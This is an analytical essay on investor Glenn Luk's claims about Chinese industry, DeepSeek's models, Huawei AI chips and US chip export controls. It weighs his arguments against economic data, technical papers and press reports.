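# Glenn Luk on Chinese AI and Technology

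## Who is Glenn Luk, and why does he rate China's industrial capacity so highly?

Glenn Luk, an American investor and company founder, argues that Western observers underrate Chinese industry and Chinese AI labs. He thinks US limits on chip sales have hurt American firms more than they have hurt Chinese AI. He makes this case in posts on X and Bluesky and in a newsletter, which Reletter lists under the tagline *Mental models for business, investing and economic development*.

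In the AI half of the claim, training is the expensive computation that sets a model's internal numbers before anyone uses it, and inference is running the trained model to answer requests. The developer of an open-weight model publishes those numbers, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. US export controls, in force since October 2022 and revised several times, restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China.

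Most public information about Luk's career comes from his own account in *Glenn Luk* (2024), an episode of Manifold, the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast. He grew up in suburban New Jersey, with family roots in Taiwan, Hong Kong and mainland China, and studied finance and computing in Philadelphia. He meant to go to Silicon Valley, but the dot-com bubble burst and he took a job with Deutsche Bank in Hong Kong. For three years he worked on mergers and acquisitions, mostly for state-owned oil, gas and power companies that were starting to buy assets abroad. China was short of electricity at the time. Luk told Manifold that the country could not build power plants fast enough and that foreign equipment was expensive for such a poor country. He said officials were looking to Western deregulation as a model until Enron's collapse made them more cautious.

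Luk still complains about books from those years which forecast that bad bank debts would bring China down. He says he saw something different on the ground.

In 2004 Luk moved to New York and joined the technology group of Investcorp, a private-equity firm based in Bahrain, where he looked at semiconductors and telecoms equipment and then business software. Around 2005 Huawei began to come up in meetings at a Texas software company that Investcorp had invested in. People there worried about Huawei, but they also thought it copied Cisco's code and would never catch up. As Luk tells it, Huawei was late to 3G, roughly level by 4G and ahead in 5G, and solar panels and electric cars then followed the same pattern. In 2014 he left to start a business with friends, built around the Healthcare.com domain, that helped Americans choose health insurance after the Affordable Care Act.

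Luk applies a rule from investing to China. In investing, he told Manifold, you must "put your money where your mouth is", and so "you have to be right". He therefore works down from the national totals to a single sector, and then to a single company's accounts. He thinks nearly everyone who looks at China sees a monolith. He is also less suspicious of the country's statistics than most. He sees "bean counters" who sometimes count the wrong things and some smoothing of the headline growth figure, but no wholesale fraud.

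The rule is good, but its weakness is that a commentator can be wrong for years without the financial losses that alert an investor to a mistake. Readers therefore have to judge Luk's record by checking his claims one at a time. Familiarity can also mislead. Logan Wright, a China economist interviewed in Garekar's *Is China's economy broken?* (2026), complains that most analysts treat China as a special case and read incoming data through the state's long-term plans. Luk is open to that charge because he says that China's large population and scarce land require it to do things differently.

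### From graduates to demand

Luk's economic argument starts with demography. By his account, the largest group of Chinese workers was born around 1985, and at least 95 per cent of them never went to college. They staffed the export factories of the 2000s and, after the 2008 financial crisis, built housing and railways. China now produces 10 to 11 million graduates a year, including those from vocational schools. An economy with that many engineers and technicians can move from construction to making cars and batteries. Luk's example is the electric-car maker BYD, which hires tens of thousands of graduates. He discussed the same phases with the podcaster TP Huang in February 2026. In *Discussion with Glenn Luk on China's investment priorities over past 30 years*, Huang (2026) describes each phase as sensible for its time and expects the next one to favour the power grid and clean energy.

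Second, factory work teaches skills that trade figures do not capture, and Luk thinks these skills are probably the main source of long-run growth. Skilled workers produce more, so they earn more, and they eventually spend what they earn, so demand comes last. Luk sees China as stimulating its economy by keeping people in work with rising pay, whereas Western governments in a slump send out cheques.

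The chain from better skills to higher incomes depends on productivity, and the evidence there is a problem for Luk. In a June 2023 column that a forum member reposted (broadsword, in *Chinese Economics Thread*), Ho Lok-sang describes a 2020 World Bank working paper by Loren Brandt and his team. It found that growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra workers and capital do not explain, had stalled. Ho suspected that this account was incomplete. But if Brandt's team is right, much of the growth since 2008 came from adding capital, and the link between skills and incomes is weaker than Luk's argument requires.

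Michael Pettis, a finance professor at Peking University, starts instead with households that consume too little. In *Is China's High-Quality Investment Output Economically Viable?*, Pettis (2026) argues that Beijing's high growth target becomes an investment target because Beijing can order banks and local governments to invest but cannot order people to consume. In his account, the money went into infrastructure after 2008, into property in the middle of the 2010s, and into factories once the property bubble burst in 2021–22. Households paid for part of this through transfers to companies and the state, which held their spending down further, and the surplus output went abroad.

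Pettis defines overinvestment as spending $100 of real resources on a project that yields less than $100 of value, however good the railway or factory. This definition matters for everything Luk says. Somebody has to absorb the loss, though debt hides it for a time. Pettis's main evidence is that China's debt has outgrown its GDP for fifteen years. Chinese banks lend chiefly for investment, so if that investment paid for itself, debt should not keep outgrowing GDP over the medium term. He points to the Soviet Union in the 1960s, Brazil in the 1970s and Japan in the 1980s, all of which built impressive things before their growth faltered. In another article, *What Will It Take for China's GDP to Grow at 4–5 Percent*, he argues that China can keep growing at that pace only if other large economies give up some of their own manufacturing and investment, or if China shifts towards consumption.

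Brad Setser, an economist at the Council on Foreign Relations, reaches a similar view by studying China's trade accounts. He has argued that China's official figures understate its external surplus, and that the country relies on foreign buyers because its households buy too little.

On property, Luk accepts that China built badly but thinks location was a bigger problem than volume, with too few homes in the biggest cities and too many in poor provinces such as Guizhou. In April 2024 he said the slump had fallen mainly on the richest 5 to 10 per cent, who would start spending again once they had accepted their losses. He called this a "wait and see game". Two years later Pettis was still writing that Beijing had been unable to speed up consumption growth.

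The disagreement is sharpest over cars. In the same interview, Luk denied that China had too much capacity for electric vehicles. He said it needed five times as much, which meant adding the equivalent of South Korea's car output every year until 2033. South Korea makes about 4 million vehicles a year, so nine years of such growth would add some 36 million to China's annual capacity. Chinese buyers took about 25 million vehicles of all kinds in 2023. Unless the home market grows enormously, a large share of those cars would have to be sold abroad, where governments can block them. Luk's argument does much less to explain who would buy the cars than how China could build the plants.

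Still, Pettis concedes much of what Luk most wants to establish. He calls China's technology and infrastructure real and in many cases extraordinary. A country can build more industry than is good for its finances and still keep the capacity, as Japan could still make cars when its economy stagnated in the 1990s. That capacity may be all Luk needs to argue that China can compete in technology. But his optimism about Chinese growth also depends on the investment earning a return, and Pettis's debt figures are evidence against that.

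### Solar panels, railways and gallium

Luk likes to express large claims as calculations. In July 2025 he equated the Middle East's 830 billion barrels of oil reserves with 11,300 gigawatts (GW) of solar panels running for 25 years. The panels would cover 158,200 square kilometres, about 1.6 per cent of China's area, and building them at 300 GW a year would take 37 years.

A barrel of oil holds about 1.7 megawatt-hours of heat, so the reserves hold about 1.41 million terawatt-hours (TWh). One gigawatt of panels running at full power around the clock for 25 years would produce 219 TWh. Real panels average a fraction of full power, known as the capacity factor, which is around 14 per cent across China and perhaps 20 per cent at a sunny desert site. The comparison depends most on whether the oil is counted as heat or as the useful energy it yields. An oil-fired power station turns roughly 35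 per cent of the heat into electricity and a car engine turns perhaps 25 per cent into motion, while solar panels deliver electricity directly.

| Share of the oil's heat put to use | Capacity factor of the panels | Panels needed | Years at 300 GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 32,200 GW | 107 |
| 100% | 14% | 46,000 GW | 153 |
| 35% | 20% | 11,300 GW | 38 |
| 35% | 14% | 16,100 GW | 54 |
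| 25% | 14% | 11,500 GW | 38 |

Luk's figure therefore holds if one compares useful work on both sides and assumes either fairly strong sunshine or fairly inefficient engines. If one compares raw heat instead, the job takes three to four times as long. Ageing panels and losses in storage and transmission might cut output by another 15 per cent, which would stretch 38 years to about 45. The land figure is reasonable, because 14 square kilometres per gigawatt leaves normal gaps between the rows of panels.

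Panels with a 25-year life would start to wear out before the 37 years of building were over, so at 300 GW a year the fleet would level off at 7,500 GW and never reach 11,300. The total energy is still correct, because each year's panels deliver 25 years of power. It is better to read the sum as a rate, with each year's production doing the work of about 22 billion barrels of oil over its life.

China's factories can supply Luk's 300 GW a year. The China Electricity Council, a trade body, expects more than 300 GW of new clean generation in 2026, according to The Star's *China’s energy future runs on old technology* (2026). That figure includes wind turbines, but the factories also make solar modules for export. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, puts those exports at around 236 GW in 2024 alone. Ma also reports slower export growth and a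 backlash in advanced economies, the same problem Pettis raises about another industry.

Luk knows railways better than any other sector. He was sceptical of high-speed rail until he read the Chinese-language financial accounts of China Railway, the state operator. China Railway has published these accounts since 2013 because it sells bonds to the public. He found that passenger use had bottomed out around 2015–16 and then risen, and that critics had left out income from shops, catering and advertising at stations. He told Manifold that the existing network largely covers its own costs and that only new lines need new debt.

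He has also compared China Railway with Brightline, the private passenger railway in Florida. China Railway needs 9 years of revenue to match what it invested, compared with 29 years for Brightline. The comparison shows how much more heavily the Chinese network is used for each dollar invested. But revenue is counted before operating costs and debt payments, so the comparison doesn't show whether either railway will recover its investment.

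Luk's own figures allow a rough correction. He gave China Railway's revenue as about 200 billion, apparently in dollars, and its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation as about 70 billion. If the nine years refer to the same business, the payback measured in those earnings is nearly 26 years. Slashdot's *China's Trillion-Dollar Bet on High-Speed Rail Transformation*, which summarises a press report, puts the yearly cost of servicing the debt at $25 billion. Subtracting that from those earnings lengthens the payback to about 40 years, not counting the cost of replacing worn-out trains. The same summary describes profitable lines between the big cities and near-empty stations in Fushun, a county in Sichuan.

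Even so, the railway covers its interest. Luk says that it sets fares to repay debt at 3 to 4 per cent, not to earn a return for shareholders. He argues that the return goes to passengers and to the towns along the line. He noted with approval that fares hardly rise, and that a ticket from Beijing to Tianjin cost about 58 yuan when the line was new and much the same in 2024, although household incomes had at least tripled. A month after that interview, Fortune (2024) reported that the operator, with $870 billion in borrowing, was raising fares, which Luk had said it had room to do. But he is defending the railway with benefits that do not appear in any accounts, which is an odd argument for an investor to make. By Pettis's test, the verdict depends on how large those benefits are, and nobody in this dispute has measured them well.

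His third example concerns skill. Chipmakers and radar builders depend on gallium, a minor metal that refiners recover as a by-product of making alumina. China banned its export to the United States in December 2024, and that month Luk used the metal in a thread to illustrate engineering skill that America has lost. In the Manifold interview, he explained more fully that manufacturing is a trade that masters pass on to apprentices. When American firms moved production to Asia, beginning with Korea and Taiwan long before China, no young workers were left to learn it at home, and the suppliers moved too. The United States has produced no gallium from raw material since 1987, which fits his argument but could also be because cheap Chinese metal left no reason to produce any. In that case, a guaranteed price might bring production back faster than Luk's account implies. Luk does not claim that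 China beats America on every measure of manufacturing, and he pointed out that the United States still makes more per person.

### Electricity and AI

There is little sign that Luk counts electricity among China's advantages in AI, even though AI data centres need a great deal of power and he once advised Chinese power companies. In the Manifold interview he mentions AI only in passing, while discussing the upkeep of railway lines, and he treats clean energy as a new outlet for investment after property. Huang, describing the 2026 episode, links the grid to energy and technological independence but does not mention AI. The solar calculation is about oil. Other people have argued that China's electricity supply gives it an advantage in AI, and this argument is worth testing because, if correct, it would strengthen Luk's case.

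China is building generating capacity much faster than the United States. It added 543 GW in 2025 and is expected to add more than 3,400 GW over the next five years, almost six times as much as the United States, according to Energy Connects' *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). That five-year addition roughly equals China's total capacity at the end of 2024, based on an International Energy Agency figure cited in *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026). Capacity figures overstate solar's contribution because panels produce nothing at night, so consumption is a useful second measure. The Star reports a forecast that Chinese consumption will grow by 5 to 6 per cent in 2026. American demand stayed roughly flat for twenty years, and the country fell behind in building new plants, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China vs U.S*. The same article cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that US data centres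 could be 44 GW short of power within three years.

China expects no such shortage. Goldman Sachs estimates that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need (Fortune, 2026). The energy analyst David Fishman told Fortune (2025) that if AI grew too fast for wind and solar farms to keep up, China could fall back on idle coal plants, which he called "not preferable" but "doable".

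Beijing has started to plan for this. Ma writes that its new five-year energy plan treats computing as a load on the grid and calls for connecting data centres directly to wind and solar farms, many of them in western regions such as Inner Mongolia and Ningxia where power goes to waste. The first AI data centre to run entirely on green power opened in Ningxia in June 2026 with its own 500-megawatt wind and solar project, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Grid*. By comparison, a single site under construction in Wyoming has an initial target of 1,800 megawatts, according to ruima, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

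For AI data centres, the availability of power matters more than its price. Electricity in Ningxia can cost as little as five cents a kilowatt-hour, according to Fortune. At that price, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full capacity for a year would pay about $440 million, while its chips and buildings would cost tens of billions of dollars. Halving the power bill would barely change the total. In America, power is often unavailable, and finished chips can sit idle while a data centre waits to be connected.

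Plentiful power lets Chinese firms use domestic chips that do less work per unit of energy than Nvidia's and make up the difference by running more of them. The Daily Star describes this possibility but says the gains have not arrived. It cites the research firm Bernstein, which found that China has lagged the United States in building data centres and bringing computing power online. Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest American companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suspects that part of the gap reflects Chinese firms' use of state-backed data centres, which would not show up in their own spending, but says the question needs more work.

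On this evidence, chips rather than power limit Chinese AI today. Spare electricity would matter far more if Chinese factories could make good AI chips in the same numbers as solar panels. Luk said in 2024 that chips were "potentially" the next industry to follow Huawei's path.

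## What did Luk say about DeepSeek, and was he right?

DeepSeek, an AI lab in Hangzhou, provided the first serious test of Luk's suggestion that chips might follow Huawei's path. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. V3 was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the best American models of the time, especially in mathematics and coding. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model it made by training V3 further on problems with known answers. This training adjusted the parameters according to whether each answer was right, and the model learned to reason at length before replying. Epoch AI, a research group, judged R1 to be on a par with OpenAI's reasoning model o1.

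By Monday 27 January DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. That day Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17 per cent, cutting the company's value by almost $600 billion. Most commentators blamed DeepSeek. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* suggests instead that someone had tipped off traders about the tariffs on Taiwanese chips that Donald Trump announced later that day. DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and had trained it on Nvidia chips. TSMC, which makes those chips in Taiwan, fell 12 per cent, and there was no second fall after Trump spoke.

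But the article presents no evidence of a leak, and the theory doesn't explain well why AMD, whose chips TSMC also makes, fell only 6 per cent. The week's delay is also less odd given that more than a million people downloaded the app over the weekend just before the fall. DeepSeek probably did move the shares, but investors may have drawn the wrong lesson, since cheaper AI may lead people to use so much more of it that demand for chips rises.

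### The $5.6 million model

Much of the alarm came from one number, DeepSeek's estimate that training cost $5.576 million. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reached that figure by counting 2.788 million GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour) and assuming a rent of $2 for each. Pre-training, in which the model learns from a huge body of text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. The chips were Nvidia H800s, a weakened version of the H100 that Nvidia could for a time legally sell to China. DeepSeek had 2,048 of them, so the work would have taken about 57 days.

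Some Americans did not believe it. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, claimed that DeepSeek had access to as many as 50,000 H100s, which TechPowerUp calls unsubstantiated. Luk mocked the dispute.

Luk was right to trust the reported GPU-hours, because outsiders can check them. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word). V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for any one token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Dividing that by the pre-training hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, which is about a third of the H800's peak at 16-bit precision and a sixth of its peak in FP8. Both fractions are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and arrives at about 2.5 million GPU-hours,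 and Epoch AI also found the accusation of misreporting implausible.

The figure covers much less than many readers assumed. DeepSeek wrote that it excludes earlier research and experiments. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* warns against using it as a guide to what such models cost. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, suggests that a final run may use a fifth or less of the computing in a whole development programme. If that held for V3, the programme's computing would have cost at least $28 million, before salaries. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, according to Reuters' *China’s DeepSeek shook the tech world* (2025), and that number is just as easy to misread. The size of DeepSeek's fleet doesn't show how many chips trained V3, because a company could own 50,000 chips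 and still train one model on 2,048 of them.

In the same month Luk speculated that closer work with Huawei and other chip designers might matter most. It was a shrewd guess, and such work had already begun. TechPowerUp published *Reports Suggest DeepSeek Running Inference on Huawei Ascend 910C AI GPUs* (2025) on 29 January. Jiang reported in *Huawei cloud unit powers DeepSeek models in China’s bid for AI autonomy* that Huawei's cloud business worked with a Beijing start-up over the Lunar New Year holidays to offer V3 and R1 to its customers. Both reports concern inference rather than training.

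Meanwhile, Nvidia had been doing what Luk hoped Huawei would do. A year later, the chairman of the House China committee, citing company records, wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek technical support to get the most out of its H800s. Nvidia called the result "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026).

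### The thread on eight-bit numbers

Luk returned to the subject on 24 August 2025 with a long thread on X. He began with FP8, a family of formats that store a number in eight bits, and credited it with cutting DeepSeek's costs. Developers had usually trained models using 16-bit numbers. Halving the bits halves the memory each number takes and, in theory, doubles the speed of the main calculations.

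Eight-bit numbers cover a narrow range. DeepSeek chose a version called E4M3, which has four bits for the exponent and three for the digits, and cannot go above 448. Engineers therefore divide a table of numbers by a scale before storing it and multiply by the same scale afterwards. If one scale serves a whole table, a single huge value requires a large scale, which pushes the small values towards zero. DeepSeek gave each small block its own scale. A block was 128 numbers for the signals passing through the model and a 128-by-128 square for its parameters.

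DeepSeek also had to work round a weakness in the H800, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up FP8 products. In one test this produced errors of nearly 2 per cent. Its engineers moved the running totals to more precise circuits after every 128 elements. In trials on two smaller models, the standard measure of prediction error for FP8 training then stayed within 0.25 per cent of that for the 16-bit version.

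V3 was cheap to train mainly because of its "mixture of experts" design, which leaves most of the model idle at any moment, and FP8 was a secondary saving. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 11 times as many GPU-hours as V3. But Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, which is also 11 times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text. The two companies therefore got about the same amount of arithmetic out of each GPU-hour. FP8 probably helped DeepSeek match Meta's rate on chips with slower connections between them.

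Luk then turned to V3.1, which DeepSeek had just released. Trivium China's *DeepSeek nudges Chinese chipmakers on FP8 support* (2025) reports that DeepSeek described "UE8M0 FP8" in a pinned comment as designed for Chinese chips that were about to come out. Shares in Chinese chipmakers jumped, but Trivium thought the market had misunderstood.

The name is confusing because UE8M0 is the format of the scale that each block shares, not of the model's numbers. The letters stand for unsigned, eight bits of exponent and no bits for digits, so the format only represents powers of two, such as ½, 1, 2, 4 and 8. Suppose the largest value in a block is 1,000. To bring it down to 448, the scale must be at least 1,000 ÷ 448, or 2.23. UE8M0 has nothing between 2 and 4, so the scale rounds up to 4, and the chip stores the largest value as roughly 250.

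Rounding up leaves the top of the range unused and moves the smallest values in the block closer to the point where FP8 rounds them to zero. In return, the chip can apply the scale by adjusting an exponent, which takes simpler circuits than a full multiplication. The scale also takes one byte instead of the four for a standard 32-bit scale.

Luk thought DeepSeek had proposed a format, UE8M0, that Nvidia did not support. He expected Chinese chipmakers that built for it to have a first-mover advantage, and Nvidia's hold on training to weaken. At least one Chinese company was ready. Ignore Previous Directions' *floating points* (2025) mentions that Cambricon supported UE8M0 in hardware.

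### Nvidia had the format first

Both of Luk's premises appear to be wrong. Wallstreetcn's *What is the UE8M0 FP8 that ignites domestic computing power chips?* (2025) reports that the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes open hardware designs, released its microscaling specification in 2023. Microscaling gives each small block of numbers a shared scale, which in this specification is the same eight-bit power of two. Nvidia was one of the companies behind the specification. Wallstreetcn also reports that Nvidia built the format into Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100 and H800.

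DeepSeek acknowledged this in the V3 paper, eight months before Luk's thread. Its engineers called their method "highly consistent with the idea of microscaling formats", cited the 2023 work and noted that Nvidia had announced support for these formats in Blackwell. They also used power-of-two scales for some of V3's calculations, on Nvidia H800s. According to Agentpedia, DeepSeek's own library for multiplying tables of numbers takes UE8M0 scales on Blackwell and 32-bit scales on the older chips.

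PyTorch and the cloud company Nebius have since trained DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3 this way on 256 Nvidia Blackwell chips, 41 per cent faster than a 16-bit baseline. Faster communication between chips gave a 32 per cent gain by itself. Using microscaled FP8 for part of the calculation added a further 7 per cent, taking the rate from 859 to 918 tokens a second. A gain of that size seems unlikely to decide which company's chips a lab trains on.

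Part of Luk's argument holds if it is limited to China. US export controls barred Blackwell chips from the country, and the main AI chip that Nvidia could legally sell there in August 2025, the H20, was from the older generation, which had no built-in support for block scales. A Chinese chip with UE8M0 therefore offered buyers something the legal Nvidia product lacked. But that advantage came from the export controls, and Huawei was late to use it. Its 910C, the chip DeepSeek had been running its models on, does not support FP8, so DeepSeek had to convert the models to eight-bit whole numbers first. Huawei added FP8 support with the Ascend 950 series in 2026.

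### Which chips trained V4?

Luk's forecast was already in dispute when he made it. In August 2025, the press reported that trouble with training on Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next big model. Luk rejected those reports. Later evidence leans against him but is not conclusive.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, fifteen months after R1. The Pro version has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token, and the smaller Flash version has 284 billion, of which 13 billion are active. Baptista reported for Reuters that Huawei said it had played a part in training Flash, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had used Nvidia chips for V4.

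In December 2025, however, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Middlemen had reportedly installed the chips in data centres abroad, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that a senior Trump administration official made the same accusation two months later and said the chips were in Inner Mongolia. The official would not explain how the government got this information.

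*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical paper on the model, suggests that the company's engineers still developed mainly on Nvidia hardware. They tested their method of spreading the model across many chips on both Nvidia and Huawei hardware. But when they explain how they made training exactly repeatable, they describe the internal units of Nvidia's processors and replacing Nvidia's standard library for matrix multiplication. This evidence is circumstantial, but it agrees with the official's account.

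Huawei's own claim is also modest, covering only part of Flash's training at an unspecified stage. By the six-operations rule, pre-training Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations and pre-training Flash on 32 trillion took about 2.5 × 10²⁴. Even if Huawei's chips had done all of Flash's pre-training, they would have done about a fifth of the two models' total. Cunningham concludes that nobody has established that Huawei hardware did V4's initial pre-training.

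In June a Huawei-led team reported that it had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on about 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (James, 2026, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). Post-training refines a model after pre-training and is the shorter stage. For much of it the model generates answers, which resembles inference. Feng (2026) covered the same news in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* and added that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training. Chinese chips can be used for training, as the delivery company Meituan showed by training a model of similar size on 50,000 of them, but it takes a lot of hardware.

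### Running the models on Huawei

Luk's January guess has held up much better for inference. Before releasing V4, DeepSeek gave early access to Huawei but not to American chipmakers, though it had previously worked closely with Nvidia. Huawei's newest chips could run the model within hours of its release, but there were too few. Chow and Chen reported in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model* that DeepSeek expected limited capacity until Huawei shipped large clusters of the Ascend 950 in the second half of the year. Until then, DeepSeek charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash.

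In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that by July the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to 4,000 of Nvidia's. Cunningham estimates that such a fleet, running mostly Flash, could process 11 to 17 trillion tokens a day, compared with demand of perhaps 3 to 10 trillion from DeepSeek's paying customers.

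On 1 December DeepSeek published figures from two hours of live service on the Ascend 950. V4.1 Flash, its current small model, typically began to answer in 277 milliseconds and then produced about 138 tokens a second for each user, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Requests averaged 98,000 tokens, but the system had already processed and stored most of that text, which makes a quick start much easier. DeepSeek called the traffic substantial but did not give Huawei's share of the total. The code it released also runs on Blackwell.

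Software has done more than UE8M0 to make this possible. Nvidia's strongest protection is CUDA, the platform developers use to program its chips, because it is hard for them to leave. For V4, DeepSeek wrote most of its specialised routines in TileLang, a programming language that isn't tied to one maker's hardware. At the end of September 2026, it released Ascend support for TileLang and several of its core libraries.

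*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* (Shan and Patel, 2026) describes this as a trade. Huawei has no leading AI lab where it can prove its chips, and DeepSeek cannot buy all the computing it needs. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. This is close to what Luk had in mind in January 2025 and is the best evidence that he saw something important early.

He did not think that Nvidia was finished, and the evidence supports him on this. Cunningham estimates that the GB300, one of Nvidia's best chips, does the inference work of about three Ascend 950s but the training work of eight to ten. In training, thousands of chips must constantly exchange updates, so slow connections and breakdowns do far more harm. Losing DeepSeek's favour has not hurt Nvidia much elsewhere either. When DeepSeek withheld early access to V4, the analyst Ben Bajarin told Reuters that the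 effect on Nvidia and AMD would be minimal because most businesses do not run DeepSeek's models. He added that AI coding tools had cut the time needed to adapt software to a new chip from months to weeks. That limits the harm to Nvidia from losing early access, but it also makes it easier to switch away from CUDA.

Luk's forecast about training now depends on DeepSeek's next model, V5. DeepSeek plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, names the 950 as the main chip. Cunningham's estimates for a larger model imply that 16,000 of these chips would need about two months to repeat V4-Pro's pre-training, or between six weeks and six months depending on their efficiency and how often they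 broke down. V5 will presumably need more computing than that, and DeepSeek is already using its Huawei chips to serve customers.

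## Have US chip controls backfired, as Luk argues?

DeepSeek is moving to Huawei largely because US rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Luk thinks those rules have backfired. He argues that they pushed Chinese firms to do more with less computing power and gave a fragmented chip industry a reason to coordinate, while Nvidia and other American companies lost long-term advantages. He also rejects the main reason for the rules, which is the idea that the first country to build AGI (AI as capable as people at nearly all mental work) will gain a lasting lead. He calls this a "fanciful theory".

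Luk compares the controls to the Maginot Line, the forts that France built along its German border in the 1930s and that the German army went around in 1940. The comparison implies that the US has blocked one way for China to get chips and make progress, but that China is doing both in other ways.

### Four years of changing rules

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed of their connections to other chips. Officials expected Chinese buyers to be left with the V100, a chip from 2017, according to Gregory Allen's report for CSIS. Nvidia kept the processing power but slowed the connections. It turned finished A100s into legal A800s by blowing tiny fuses it had built into them to work around manufacturing defects. The H800 needed only a little more redesign.

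Officials knew by December 2022 that the policy was not working, but they did not ban the two chips until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China exceeded $9 billion over roughly that year, including sales of chips that few people use for AI.

Nvidia's next legal chip, the H20, was poor for training but good for inference. China had bought almost $18 billion worth by April 2025, when the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for it, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Washington relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports. In December 2025 President Trump let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese buyers for a quarter of the revenue. Regulators have approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to buyers including Alibaba and Tencent, according to the commentary *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026).

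A rule in force since 19 November 2026 deals with chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule covers the supply of chips but not their rental. A bill to control rental passed the House by 369 votes to 22 in January and is still before the Senate.

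The Maginot comparison fits the A800, the H800 and the rented chips well, except that Washington can change its limits, whereas France could not move its forts. But Washington changes them slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) recommended controls on remote access almost 22 months before they came.

### Did scarcity make Chinese labs more efficient?

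Luk points to DeepSeek's low-level programming of the H800. That chip's weakness was its slow connections, so DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of its 132 processing units for moving data between chips. They wrote some of that code in PTX, a language closer to the hardware than the one most CUDA programmers use. John Villasenor made the same argument in *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (Brookings, 2025). He thinks American labs with plenty of chips feel less pressure to use them well, and that the controls may be speeding up Chinese AI.

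Dario Amodei disagreed that week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and has long lobbied for tighter controls. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given standard was falling about fourfold a year. American labs had trained comparable models about a year before V3, and he put V3 behind them by a factor of two. On those estimates, V3 should have cost an eighth as much to train.

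Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, his company's model, cost "a few $10M's" to train. If that means $30–40 million, it cost five to seven times as much as DeepSeek's $5.6 million, so DeepSeek did no better than the trend. That conclusion depends on the assumed rate of improvement. Amodei's own team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year in 2020, and at that rate V3 would have been well ahead of the trend. Allen cites an Epoch AI estimate of threefold a year, which implies a sixfold saving, about what DeepSeek achieved.

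Allen adds that DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund, was obsessed with efficient computing before the controls existed. Heim and Huang, researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, point out that finding ways to use fewer chips may first require many chips for trial and error. DeepSeek had access to a cluster of 10,000 A100s. The controls probably affected which problems its engineers worked on, such as slow connections between chips, more than how hard they tried to save money.

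Even if Luk is right about the cause, efficiency does not replace chips. Amodei argues that labs spend any savings on training better models. The Foundation for American Innovation compares this to Henry Ford finding a way to drive ten times as far on the same petrol, which would make oil reserves more valuable. DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could use them too, and a lab with ten times as many chips would still have ten times the computing power.

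Luk's other example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which makes up for weak chips by connecting 384 of them into one machine. Nvidia's equivalent, the GB200 system, connects 72. On published specifications, CloudMatrix can do about 300 quadrillion 16-bit operations a second and the GB200 system about 180 quadrillion. CloudMatrix therefore does 1.7 times as much arithmetic, but it needs more than five times as many chips and uses far more electricity.

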